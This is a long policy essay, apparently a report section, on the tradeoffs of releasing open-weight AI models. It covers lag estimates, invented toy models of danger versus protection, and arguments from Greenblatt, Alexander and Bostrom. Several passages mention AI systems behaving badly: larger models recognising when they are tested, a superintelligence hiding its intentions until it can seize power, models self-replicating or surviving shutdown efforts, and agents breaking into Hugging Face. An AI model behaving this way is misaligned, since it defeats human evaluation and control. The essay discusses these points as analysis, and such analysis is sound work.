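Misusing open weights takes much less computing power than using them to protect against concentrated power. A gang planning one attack needs a few copies of a model for a few weeks, and can rent the chips. A country that wants to replace its American supplier has to serve millions of people every day. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. An informal estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that the world's capacity to run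 models is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. If chips become scarcer, open weights will protect less against concentrated power but be almost as dangerous as before.

Some protection doesn't require a frontier model, though. A tax office that runs its own model, for example, only needs one good enough for the job. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that analysts at RedMonk think that this "good enough" level is what counts for most buyers and that open models reached it between April and July 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. So open weights offer two kinds of protection, independence, which requires a good enough model, and a counterweight to the leaders, which requires one near the frontier.

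### A model of the lag

The following model, with invented numbers, puts the danger and the counterweight on one timeline. In month 0 the best closed model gains a dangerous ability, for example guiding someone with some training in biology through making a virus. Defenders notice at once, and their defences improve evenly until they are complete after D months. Open models gain the same ability L months after the closed one, where L is the lag. From month L to month D, attackers have the model and the defences are unfinished. The undefended share is (D − L)/D in month L and falls in a straight line to zero, so the total danger is the area of a triangle:

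danger = (D − L)² / 2D

If defences take 24 months, a lag of zero creates as much danger as 12 months without any defences. A lag of four months reduces this to 8.3 months.

For the counterweight, assume that protection halves with every six months of lag, and that it shrinks in proportion when people can't get enough chips:

protection = access to compute × 2^(−L/6)

The table assumes full access. Danger is 100 when the lag is zero and defences take 24 months, and protection is 100 when the lag is zero. The two scales are separate, so 50 points of danger do not cancel 50 points of protection.

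| Lag | Danger, defences take 12 months | Danger, defences take 24 months | Danger, defences take 48 months | Protection as a counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 months | 22 | 69 | 168 | 63 |
| 12 months | 0 | 25 | 113 | 25 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 50 | 6 |

If defences take 24 months, the coincidence claim is nearly right, because danger and protection both fall by about three-quarters after a year. But this match depends on the 24-month figure. If defences take 12 months, a four-month lag removes more than half of the danger and a little over a third of the protection. If they take 48 months, the same lag removes just as much protection but only a sixth of the danger. Delay is therefore a good trade-off when defenders are quick and a poor one when they are slow, yet people tend to ask for delay when defences look hopeless.

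### How long the lag is

Estimates of how far open models trail range from two months to ten. The sources include Epoch AI, the US government's CAISI, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
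| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Nine benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Eight benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |
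| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, published in December 2026 | 6 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculates both models' scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as level if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

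Private questions matter more because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and open models do worse where they can't see the questions. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why its own figure may be too low. In November, the ranking company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that labs can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But private tests can also exaggerate closed models' lead. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may work slightly worse than the original. The LessWrong analysis also warns that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have widened the apparent gap.

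If defences take 24 months, lengthening the lag from four months to nine would cut the modelled danger from 69 to 39 and the modelled protection from 63 to 35. Using the four-month lag for danger and the nine-month lag for protection is the same mistake as using a different baseline for each.

Observers disagreed even about how much a single model had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI. Before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably six.

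The lag also changes from day to day. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed one released 64 days earlier. Nobody had published better weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by Raschka's count. Tunguz describes a repeating cycle in which closed models pull ahead and open ones catch up. This makes it risky to extend trend lines. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a straight line through one benchmark and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. The post was half a joke, and its author warned against trusting one benchmark.

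All of these figures measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. But a hospital preparing for an attack needs to know when open models will match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. The LessWrong analysis calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. It finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, but relying on that growth would be risky for defenders.

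### When danger and protection come apart

Before public models have any dangerous ability, publishing weights does not reduce safety. It also does little to protect people from concentrated power, since a monopoly on the chatbots of 2023 would not have let anyone rule a country. Early releases help mainly by preparing for later ones. Hosting companies open, engineers learn to run the models, and offices avoid depending on one supplier.

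Once defences mature, an old model may be harmless and still useful. Ransomware that relies on last year's flaws can't enter a computer with this year's fixes, but the model that wrote it can still be used to sort tax returns. Defences protect people only once they are in place, though. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. New dangers can also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If one appeared every six months and each took 24 months to defend against, defenders would be working on four at once. Ngo, the researcher who doubts that rogue open models would gain much power, thinks attack will far outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. If he is right about biology,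 D has no end, and a longer lag only postpones the danger.

A model's danger sometimes depends on a narrow skill that has little to do with its economic usefulness. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first on a test of building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it fell significantly below the newest closed models in hacking. Kimi K3 could therefore be a serious rival to closed models for paid web development, while helping attackers less than its general scores suggested.

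Filtering the training data might let an open model compete with a monopolist's without being dangerous in biology, but in hacking this combination may not last. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than Kimi K3, though Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* still places GLM-5.3 further behind in hacking than open models are on average in general ability. A small model that could only design viruses would be worse, because it would be dangerous without taking any customers from a monopolist.

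In the last case, progress speeds up, so a lag of the same number of months means a wider gap in ability. According to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a four-month lead lets a closed model handle tasks twice as long as an open model can, and a one-year lead lets it handle tasks eight times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same leads would mean tasks four and 64 times as long. Zvi made the same point about Kimi K3, whose lag was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". A short lag can already leave a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on an index where Fable 5 scored 60.

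The next table keeps defences at 24 months and changes how quickly a lag destroys protection. The numbers are again invented.

| Lag | Danger | Protection, slow progress (halves every 12 months) | Protection, as before (halves every 6 months) | Protection, fast progress (halves every 3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 months | 69 | 79 | 63 | 40 |
| 12 months | 25 | 50 | 25 | 6 |
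| 24 months | 0 | 25 | 6 | Less than 1 |

With fast progress, the protection nearly disappears, while the danger stays the same unless AI also speeds up the slow parts of defence, such as installing fixes and making vaccines. With slow progress, a one-year lag removes three-quarters of the danger and leaves half of the protection. People who expect an explosion of AI abilities should therefore have less confidence in open weights as a counterweight than people who expect gradual improvement, unless the lag shrinks almost to nothing.

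### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the lag an "adaptation buffer" because closed models show in advance what criminals will soon be able to do, which gives society time to prepare. Her examples include training the operators of power and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. In the model, the head start of less than five months that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview is too short to finish any of the defences in the first table.

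She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay making an ability widely available, which in the model means a larger L and less protection. The other is to forecast the ability earlier, so that defenders start before any model has it. Forecasting does not reduce protection. Suppose defences take 24 months, the lag is four months, and good tests predict the ability eight months before the closed model gains it. The danger is then 25, the same as with a lag of a year, while protection stays at 63.

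When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun, but few governments acted as if it had.

She acknowledges that her argument has limits. The buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive at once or if progress is very fast. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models whose weights are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no lag for that ability. And she doesn't think adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take over, since nobody has experience with such a threat.

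Ngo's ideal is for open models to lag by a year or two, so that the world can evaluate and prepare for large risks before everyone has the model. If open models caught up, he would require a fixed period of disclosure before anyone published the weights. When he wrote this, he thought such a lag was already the status quo. By Epoch AI's later figures, it was much shorter, even allowing for the weaknesses of public benchmarks. To restore the longer lag, governments would have to hold back developers in several countries, at least one of which promotes open releases as policy.

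Enforcement can also be dangerous if danger is defined as concentrated power. Toner welcomes some friction, such as companies keeping their newest models private for a while, but she thinks that trying to withhold a given ability permanently would become ineffective and highly invasive. A state that could keep a model off every laptop would have much of the surveillance power that open weights are supposed to guard against. Some delay happens without any rule requiring it. @IT reports RedMonk's finding that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons and less for safety reviews.

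### Weaker models and consolidated power

Asawa and Gonzalez's objection applies directly to a lag of one to two years. In the first table, that lag leaves between 25 and 6 points of protection, and almost none if progress speeds up. Ngo largely accepts this because he expects the most important developments to continue in closed models. He would give up most of the protection to gain time for defences, which is reasonable if engineered pandemics worry him more than a takeover by people with exclusive access.

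The objection is weaker against the claim that open weights protect independence. A year-old open model won't restrain a company whose private systems are far ahead, but it can keep a newspaper or a court running when a supplier cuts off access or changes its rules. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI becomes the linchpin of the economy, open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". An organization can be independent in this way with a model that is merely good enough for its work. How long an old model stays good enough is uncertain, because the work will change as competitors adopt better models.

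Asawa and Gonzalez propose a solution that doesn't rely on releasing weights. Researchers at well-funded public-interest institutions could study frontier models from the inside, so governments would no longer have to learn about AI from the companies they regulate. These researchers might find a hidden loyalty in a model or expose a false safety claim. But they would not give a city a model to run if its supplier cut off access, and a government that funded them could withdraw the funding.

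Their prediction that regulators will refuse the strongest open models probably holds as long as defences are slow to build. In the model, defences that take 12 months and a four-month lag leave 22 points of danger and 63 of protection, while defences that take 24 months and a 12-month lag leave 25 points of each. Halving the time it takes to build defences is therefore slightly safer than waiting another eight months, and it keeps two and a half times as much protection. Whether anyone can halve it depends on DNA suppliers, hospital technicians and vaccine factories, most of whom have no say in whether a developer publishes its weights.

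## Why some people worried about AI catastrophe accept open weights

Few people who think AI could kill everyone are leading the campaign against open weights. Scott Alexander, who shares the worry, wrote in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made the issue a centrepiece of its activism. Some people in this camp think outsiders need the weights to do safety research, some would rather use their political influence on other things, and some fear a future run by a handful of companies. These reasons don't depend on one another.

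### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has put numbers on the research argument for open weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological weapons. The next month, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) guessed that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had it. An expected figure averages over all possible outcomes, so there might be no deaths in most years.

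Greenblatt puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million and thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". These figures account for only part of his total, since 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 expected deaths a year, and even 0.2% gives only 60,000. The rest has to come from pandemics much worse than COVID, or from one attack inspiring others, as mass shootings seem to. Greenblatt mentions both possibilities but doesn't say how much each contributes. The table gives one breakdown that reaches his total, using invented numbers.

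| Deaths in the pandemic | Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.15% | 45,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 500 million | 0.005% | 25,000 |
| Total | 0.185% | 100,000 |

More than half of the expected deaths in this estimate come from the two larger pandemics, whose combined chance of about one in 2,900 a year is too small to check against experience. The 30 million figure is also a high estimate that includes unreported deaths. With the confirmed count of about 7 million, a 0.1% annual chance gives only 7,000 expected deaths a year.

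When Greenblatt posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo compared the figure with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics. These killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people at today's population, so Greenblatt's guess would add about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that there were more formal models based on expert surveys, but he thought they were not yet public.

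The estimate of 100,000 also covers all open models above this level of ability together, not each one separately, and it is unclear which model would reach that level first. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, properly tested, was already above it, and the later laboratory trial with beginners did not settle the question.

### What the deaths would buy

Leaving AI takeover aside, Greenblatt thinks releasing such models does more harm than good. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with only selling access, and he doubts it would.

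His case for release depends on the danger that AI systems take over. He put the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaging over takeover and other causes. Outside researchers with the weights can train a model however they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks lowers the risk of takeover and of coups.

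He doesn't calculate how large these benefits must be, but we can do so from his figures. An expected loss of 20% of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion deaths. If dangerous open models circulated for three years before better defences arrived and killed 300,000 people, release would break even if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 5,500. If they killed three times as many, the reduction would need to be one part in 1,800. Someone who expects AI to kill only 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 27 to offset the original 300,000 deaths, which is a lot to expect from publishing weights.

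So the error in the 100,000 estimate hardly matters to someone who shares Greenblatt's fears. It matters more whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all, and a reduction of one part in 5,500 is far too small to measure. He thinks they probably do reduce it, but admits that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. One reader added that COVID seemed to make societies more reactive and less sensible, so a wave of bioterrorism could lead to worse decisions about AI when they mattered most. That effect alone could mean that open weights increase the risk of takeover.

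### Why he would not campaign

Greenblatt calls release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, so he won't argue for it publicly. He also thinks a company that released such a model would be taking an aggressive step on everyone else's behalf, unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

Greenblatt also thinks campaigning against release would be a mistake, at least for people who mainly fear takeover. They would be opposing something that probably helps their cause, and the political fight would be difficult because open models are popular. Some people want to oppose early releases to set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones. He finds this unconvincing because it means fighting hard for a demand that one only half believes in.

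By campaigning he means lobbying, writing op-eds, organising employees and the like. He doesn't object to people simply saying that a release is too dangerous. He also wants people to hold companies to their published safety policies, and to press them to test honestly for biological risk, filter virology out of the training data and lobby for better DNA screening. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which would leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

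### Three abilities that would change his mind

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can make algorithmic progress go about 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt on their own. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more ability out of the same chips. At that speed, 18 months of improvements would take 12. He is less sure about a third threshold, where models significantly speed up the design of new biological weapons.

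There seems to be no published test of open models against the 1.5 figure. Reaching that threshold would remove one of the present limits on the danger. Alexander notes that in 2016 he and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed that anyone with a published model could run their own frontier lab. Today people can use such a model but can't improve on it. Once a model does research well, people with enough chips could improve on it.

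GLM-5.2 has completed only a simplified version of the replication sequence, and nobody has shown that an open model can earn enough to cover its own running costs or survive a determined effort to shut it down. In mid-2026, Anthropic did not think its closed model Opus 4.8 had reached the comparable threshold for new weapons. The best open models are only a few months behind, so they are probably close to Opus 4.8's level.

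Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would stop releases at these levels on their own, which is partly why he saw little need to campaign. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) supports his guess. It attributes today's releases to overinvestment in AI, the prestige of openness, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead. It also argues that a Chinese lab whose models beat Claude or GPT probably wouldn't publish them.

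Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 despite its hacking skill is less reassuring. Greenblatt acknowledges that a company might underestimate its own model, or might gain from giving away even a very capable one, as a chip seller might.

### Which models safety researchers use

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that he had overestimated how much large models help outside research. The commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's two big models, V3 and R1, and said they used small ones with 8 or 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). If so, developers could publish their best small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep the large ones private without losing much research. Filtering biology out of a small model's training data would also lose developers little business, because customers who care about biology use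 large models anyway. Someone replied by citing research on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and predicted that researchers would move to somewhat bigger models.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 258 papers that needed weights with 137 that used closed models. It identified eight ways of using a model in research. Five, such as compressing a model, are impossible without the weights, and two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly require them. Researchers used the closed models almost entirely for the eighth, prompting, which means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs.

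This supports Greenblatt on the value of weights but not on the value of large models, since most of the open models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. But the papers cover all kinds of research, not just safety, and end in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

Newer safety research still tends to use small models, though the range of sizes is growing. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to explain other models' internal activity, ran one set of experiments on Qwen3-8B. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 350 times as large. Generating explanations for the Qwen3-8B experiments cost about $1,000, which was one reason the researchers did not extend them. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) covers 23 open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. *AgenticEval* (2025) includes models as large as DeepSeek-V3.1,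 which has 671 billion, but it tests how well models comply with safety standards, which mostly requires prompting.

One reason is that the largest models are expensive to run. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimates that running a model with eight trillion parameters takes about 100 top-end chips and costs around $10,000 a day. Most university laboratories and most criminals cannot afford that, so releasing a very large model may lead to less research and less misuse than its benchmark scores suggest.

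Hosted services are lowering this barrier. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers fine-tune open models without owning the hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, was among the first users, according to an earlier SiliconANGLE article. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models. The company publishes open models and sells the service, so the grants are also marketing.

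Large models are also useful for research, because a problem that appears mainly in them is hard to study in an 8-billion-parameter model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that larger open models are better at recognising when someone is testing them. One outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned the test so often that the results seemed unreliable. Researchers can reduce this behaviour by changing a model's activations, which they can't do through an ordinary chat service.

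Greenblatt concedes that the benefit of open weights would be substantially smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Miller and colleagues think companies could offer much more access than they do, but hold back to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. For now, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) judges closed models generally unsuitable for research on evaluation, comparison and internals. A government that required deeper access for vetted researchers could therefore get much of the benefit Greenblatt describes without deaths from the misuse of open weights. That benefit might not last, since companies retire old models and outsiders then can't repeat earlier experiments.

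### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, but his reason is political. He expects them to prove unsustainable in the long run and is content to wait for that to become clear. He argues that societies hate preparing for disasters but react, often too strongly, once something has happened, and he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the break-in at Hugging Face. He concludes that people should use scarce political goodwill on prevention only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late.

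By this test, AI takeover deserves the effort, because a superintelligent system that intended to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, and the research needed to stop it could take years. Misuse is different because criminals don't coordinate and many of them are incompetent. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. Alexander reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects an early attack, such as anthrax letters that kill two people instead of one, to make the government panic and impose sweeping bans.

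This has some precedent. Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens within a year of the 2001 anthrax letters.

Alexander himself gives what he considers the best counter-argument. Bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts come at random, the chance of no attempt is e^(−nT), where n is the average number of attempts a year and T is the length of the interval in years.

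| Attempts per year | No attempt in 3 years | No attempt in 1 year | No attempt in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 22% | 61% | 85% |
| One | 5% | 37% | 72% |
| Four | Less than 1% | 2% | 26% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which moves the world to a lower row of the table. Even if it doesn't, he expects the hacking alone to alarm governments enough.

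But a wave of hacking might lead governments to fix software and do nothing about pathogens. A ban after the first attack also can't recall the model that the attackers used, so it works only if every model already published is still far below the thousandfold level, even after people have improved it with new tools and training. Alexander's argument therefore works well if AI progress is slow but poorly if it is fast, as people who fear takeover tend to expect.

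### What public use reveals

Publishing weights could also give earlier warning of danger. Thousands of people will try to misuse an open model, which soon shows roughly how much harm it can do. Outsiders can't test a closed model this way, and its developer may not know how much harm it can do either. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that its agents would break into Hugging Face. On this view, closed models are more worrying because their abilities can grow a long way before they face a serious test.

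The lag limits how useful these warnings are, since they concern models that the frontier has already passed. The warnings also come from harm to other people. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that without better standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They fear that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn opinion against openness altogether. Alexander expects much the same sequence and is willing to wait for it.

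### Critics who think the danger is underrated

Other people who worry about catastrophe think their colleagues are too relaxed about open weights. Stephen Casper, who has catalogued the technical problems of open-weight safety, said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the AI safety community might need to do more in 2026. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers should open every model that doesn't pose catastrophic risks. But he warned that publishing ever more capable models indefinitely could create an unstable world, according to openparliament.ca.

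*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) criticises forecasts that leave out open models. Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay "The Adolescence of Technology" never mentions open models, although most of the defences it proposes assume that bad actors can't get the weights. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, also leaves them out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, argued to the critic that a minor lab might publish a model in 2028 as capable as the best of early 2027, but that governments and companies would by then have many superintelligent systems. He thought their surveillance would probably catch any terrorist group building a weapon, and that they would know how to limit the damage if it didn't.

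The critic answers that AI models already give early help with biological weapons, while the defensive army doesn't exist yet. The defence would also need near-worldwide surveillance of everyone who runs an open model. No single country could impose that on the rest, and it would itself be a route to permanent control. The critic doesn't want to regulate open models today and sees them as one of the few checks on the power of the leading labs.

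### Power as a separate ground

The programmer antirez thinks an event that kills off humanity is possible, but he thinks the danger comes from a few chief executives making choices for everyone without a mandate. Alexander gives this concern some weight too. He writes that without open weights, there are fewer ways to stay independent of the big companies, and they are harder, so openness deserves a chance.

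People who favour openness on different grounds would respond differently to the same events.

| Event | Research | Politics | Fear of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers give safety researchers full access | Much weaker | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| An AI-assisted attack kills a few people | Somewhat weaker, as the expected deaths rise | The reason for waiting disappears | Unchanged |
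| Open models fall two years behind | Somewhat weaker | Less need to act | The counterweight mostly goes, independence partly remains |
| An open model can speed up AI research by half | Reverses, on Greenblatt's view | Depends on whether a warning came first | Stronger, if the alternative is that one company has the ability alone |

In the last case, people who have so far been allies would disagree. Greenblatt would want the weights kept private, while someone who fears exclusive access would worry most about a company having such a model to itself. Forethought's idea of controlled sharing might satisfy both.

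## Weighing the two catastrophes in one calculation

Comparing the danger of a release with the protection it offers requires putting deaths and lost freedom on one scale. Most people dislike doing this, but whoever decides about a release does it anyway, because they accept a greater risk of mass misuse if they publish the weights and of concentrated power if they withhold them.

### The break-even condition

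Release is the better choice when

fall in the chance of irreversible concentration × how bad it would be > rise in expected misuse harm

The right-hand side is easier to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a success would cause, then subtracts the harm expected in the baseline. It scales the AI-enabled harm by a multiplier for the form of release, which is 1 for public access through a developer's servers and can be higher for open weights. The paper acknowledges that using a single multiplier is a simplification.

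Nobody can count attempts in the same way for the left-hand side, and there is no agreed unit for how bad a lasting takeover would be. One could ask how many deaths would be as bad as the permanent loss of self-government, not counting the people the new rulers kill.

In the first section's invented example, release raises the ten-year chance of a mass-misuse catastrophe from 2.0% to 2.3% and lowers the chance of a power-concentration catastrophe from 5.0% to 4.6%. The rise in misuse risk could come from 50 attempts, each with a 0.046% chance of success instead of 0.040%, a difference far too small for any laboratory trial to detect. This section also assumes that a misuse catastrophe kills 30 million people and that a takeover kills 10 million on average, since the number of people dictators kill varies widely.

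### The same release counted three ways

| What counts | Harm the release adds | Harm it prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 90,000 expected deaths | 40,000 expected deaths | Against release |
| Permanent loss of self-government only | None | 0.4 points of risk | For release |
| Both, with the loss of self-government as bad as 20 million deaths | 90,000 | 120,000 | For release |

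In the mixed calculation, a takeover counts as 30 million deaths, made up of 10 million actual deaths and 20 million for the loss of self-government. Release comes out better by the equivalent of 30,000 deaths. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Value in the mixed calculation | Value at which the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of concentration | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
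| Rise in the chance of mass misuse | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Deaths in a misuse catastrophe | 30 million | 40 million |
| Deaths in a takeover | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Badness of losing self-government | 20 million deaths | 12.5 million deaths |

Changing either probability by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to change the answer, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. Someone who counts only self-government needs to know only whether release helps or harms it. Release would be the worse choice if the open model were so far behind the frontier that it mainly helped leaders who want an obedient army.

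The last row is a value judgement, and reasonable people could differ on it by a factor of a thousand. If the takeover covered the whole world, 12.5 million deaths would be one death for every 656 people who lost their say in government. If it covered one country of 340 million, there would be one death for every 27 people. Someone might easily accept the first ratio and think the second too high.

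The length of the takeover matters even more. If each year without self-government is as bad as 400,000 deaths, then 20 million deaths is equivalent to a regime that lasts 50 years, and release stops being worthwhile if the regime would fall within about 31 years. A regime that lasted a thousand years would count as 400 million deaths, and cutting its probability by just 0.022 percentage points would justify the 90,000 expected deaths. Taking "permanent" literally can therefore make the calculation favor release under almost any other assumptions, so the guess about duration needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of how much a model helps a terrorist.

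### How each catastrophe can cause the other

The calculation so far treats the two catastrophes as separate, but a mass-casualty attack could lead to a dictatorship. The day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, the German government suspended freedom of the press and of assembly in an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945. The fire killed nobody, so the number of deaths matters less than who is in power and what they want to do. Indira Gandhi, by contrast, ruled India by emergency powers from 1975 to 1977, then held an election and lost it. After the sarin attack in Tokyo, the Japanese government tried to use an anti-subversion law against Aum Shinrikyo, but a commission refused to allow it.

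Suppose one misuse catastrophe in ten led to permanent emergency powers. The extra 0.3 points of misuse risk would then add 0.03 points of concentration risk, so release would reduce concentration risk by 0.37 points instead of 0.4. The mixed calculation would still favour release, though by less. It would break even if one misuse catastrophe in three led to such powers.

Smaller attacks are probably the bigger problem, because they are more likely. If release also made an attack that killed a few thousand people five percentage points more likely, and 8% of such attacks ended in permanent emergency rule, that would add 0.4 points to the risk of such rule and cancel all the protection that release provides. Someone who cares only about self-government would then have no reason to favour release. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, expects sweeping bans after a first small attack.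 These carry a similar danger, because banning files that are already on thousands of private computers would take a great many searches, and a government that gained the power to make them might keep it.

The effect also runs the other way. Estimates of deaths in the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. If a takeover killed 22.5 million people on average instead of 10 million, even someone who counted only deaths would find the two sides equal. This is speculation, but a ruler whose army and economy ran on AI might be more dangerous than Mao because he would not need his subjects' work.

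Repression may also produce more people who want mass destruction, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in the Cultural Revolution leads her to invite aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears that surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and prompt more surveillance. His main example is fictional and he gives no figures, but the idea is plausible enough that we shouldn't assume a dictatorship protects against terrorism without some evidence.

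### A world that is too easy to destroy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that easy mass destruction would call for concentrated power. He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation, and some people would use it out of hatred, for extortion, or to see what would happen. Nuclear weapons are in fact hard to make, but Bostrom thinks some later invention might make mass destruction this easy.

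His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three present conditions changes. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everybody condemns, countries have no reliable way to solve their gravest common problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The pandemic that kills 30 million people would reach about a fortieth of that death toll.

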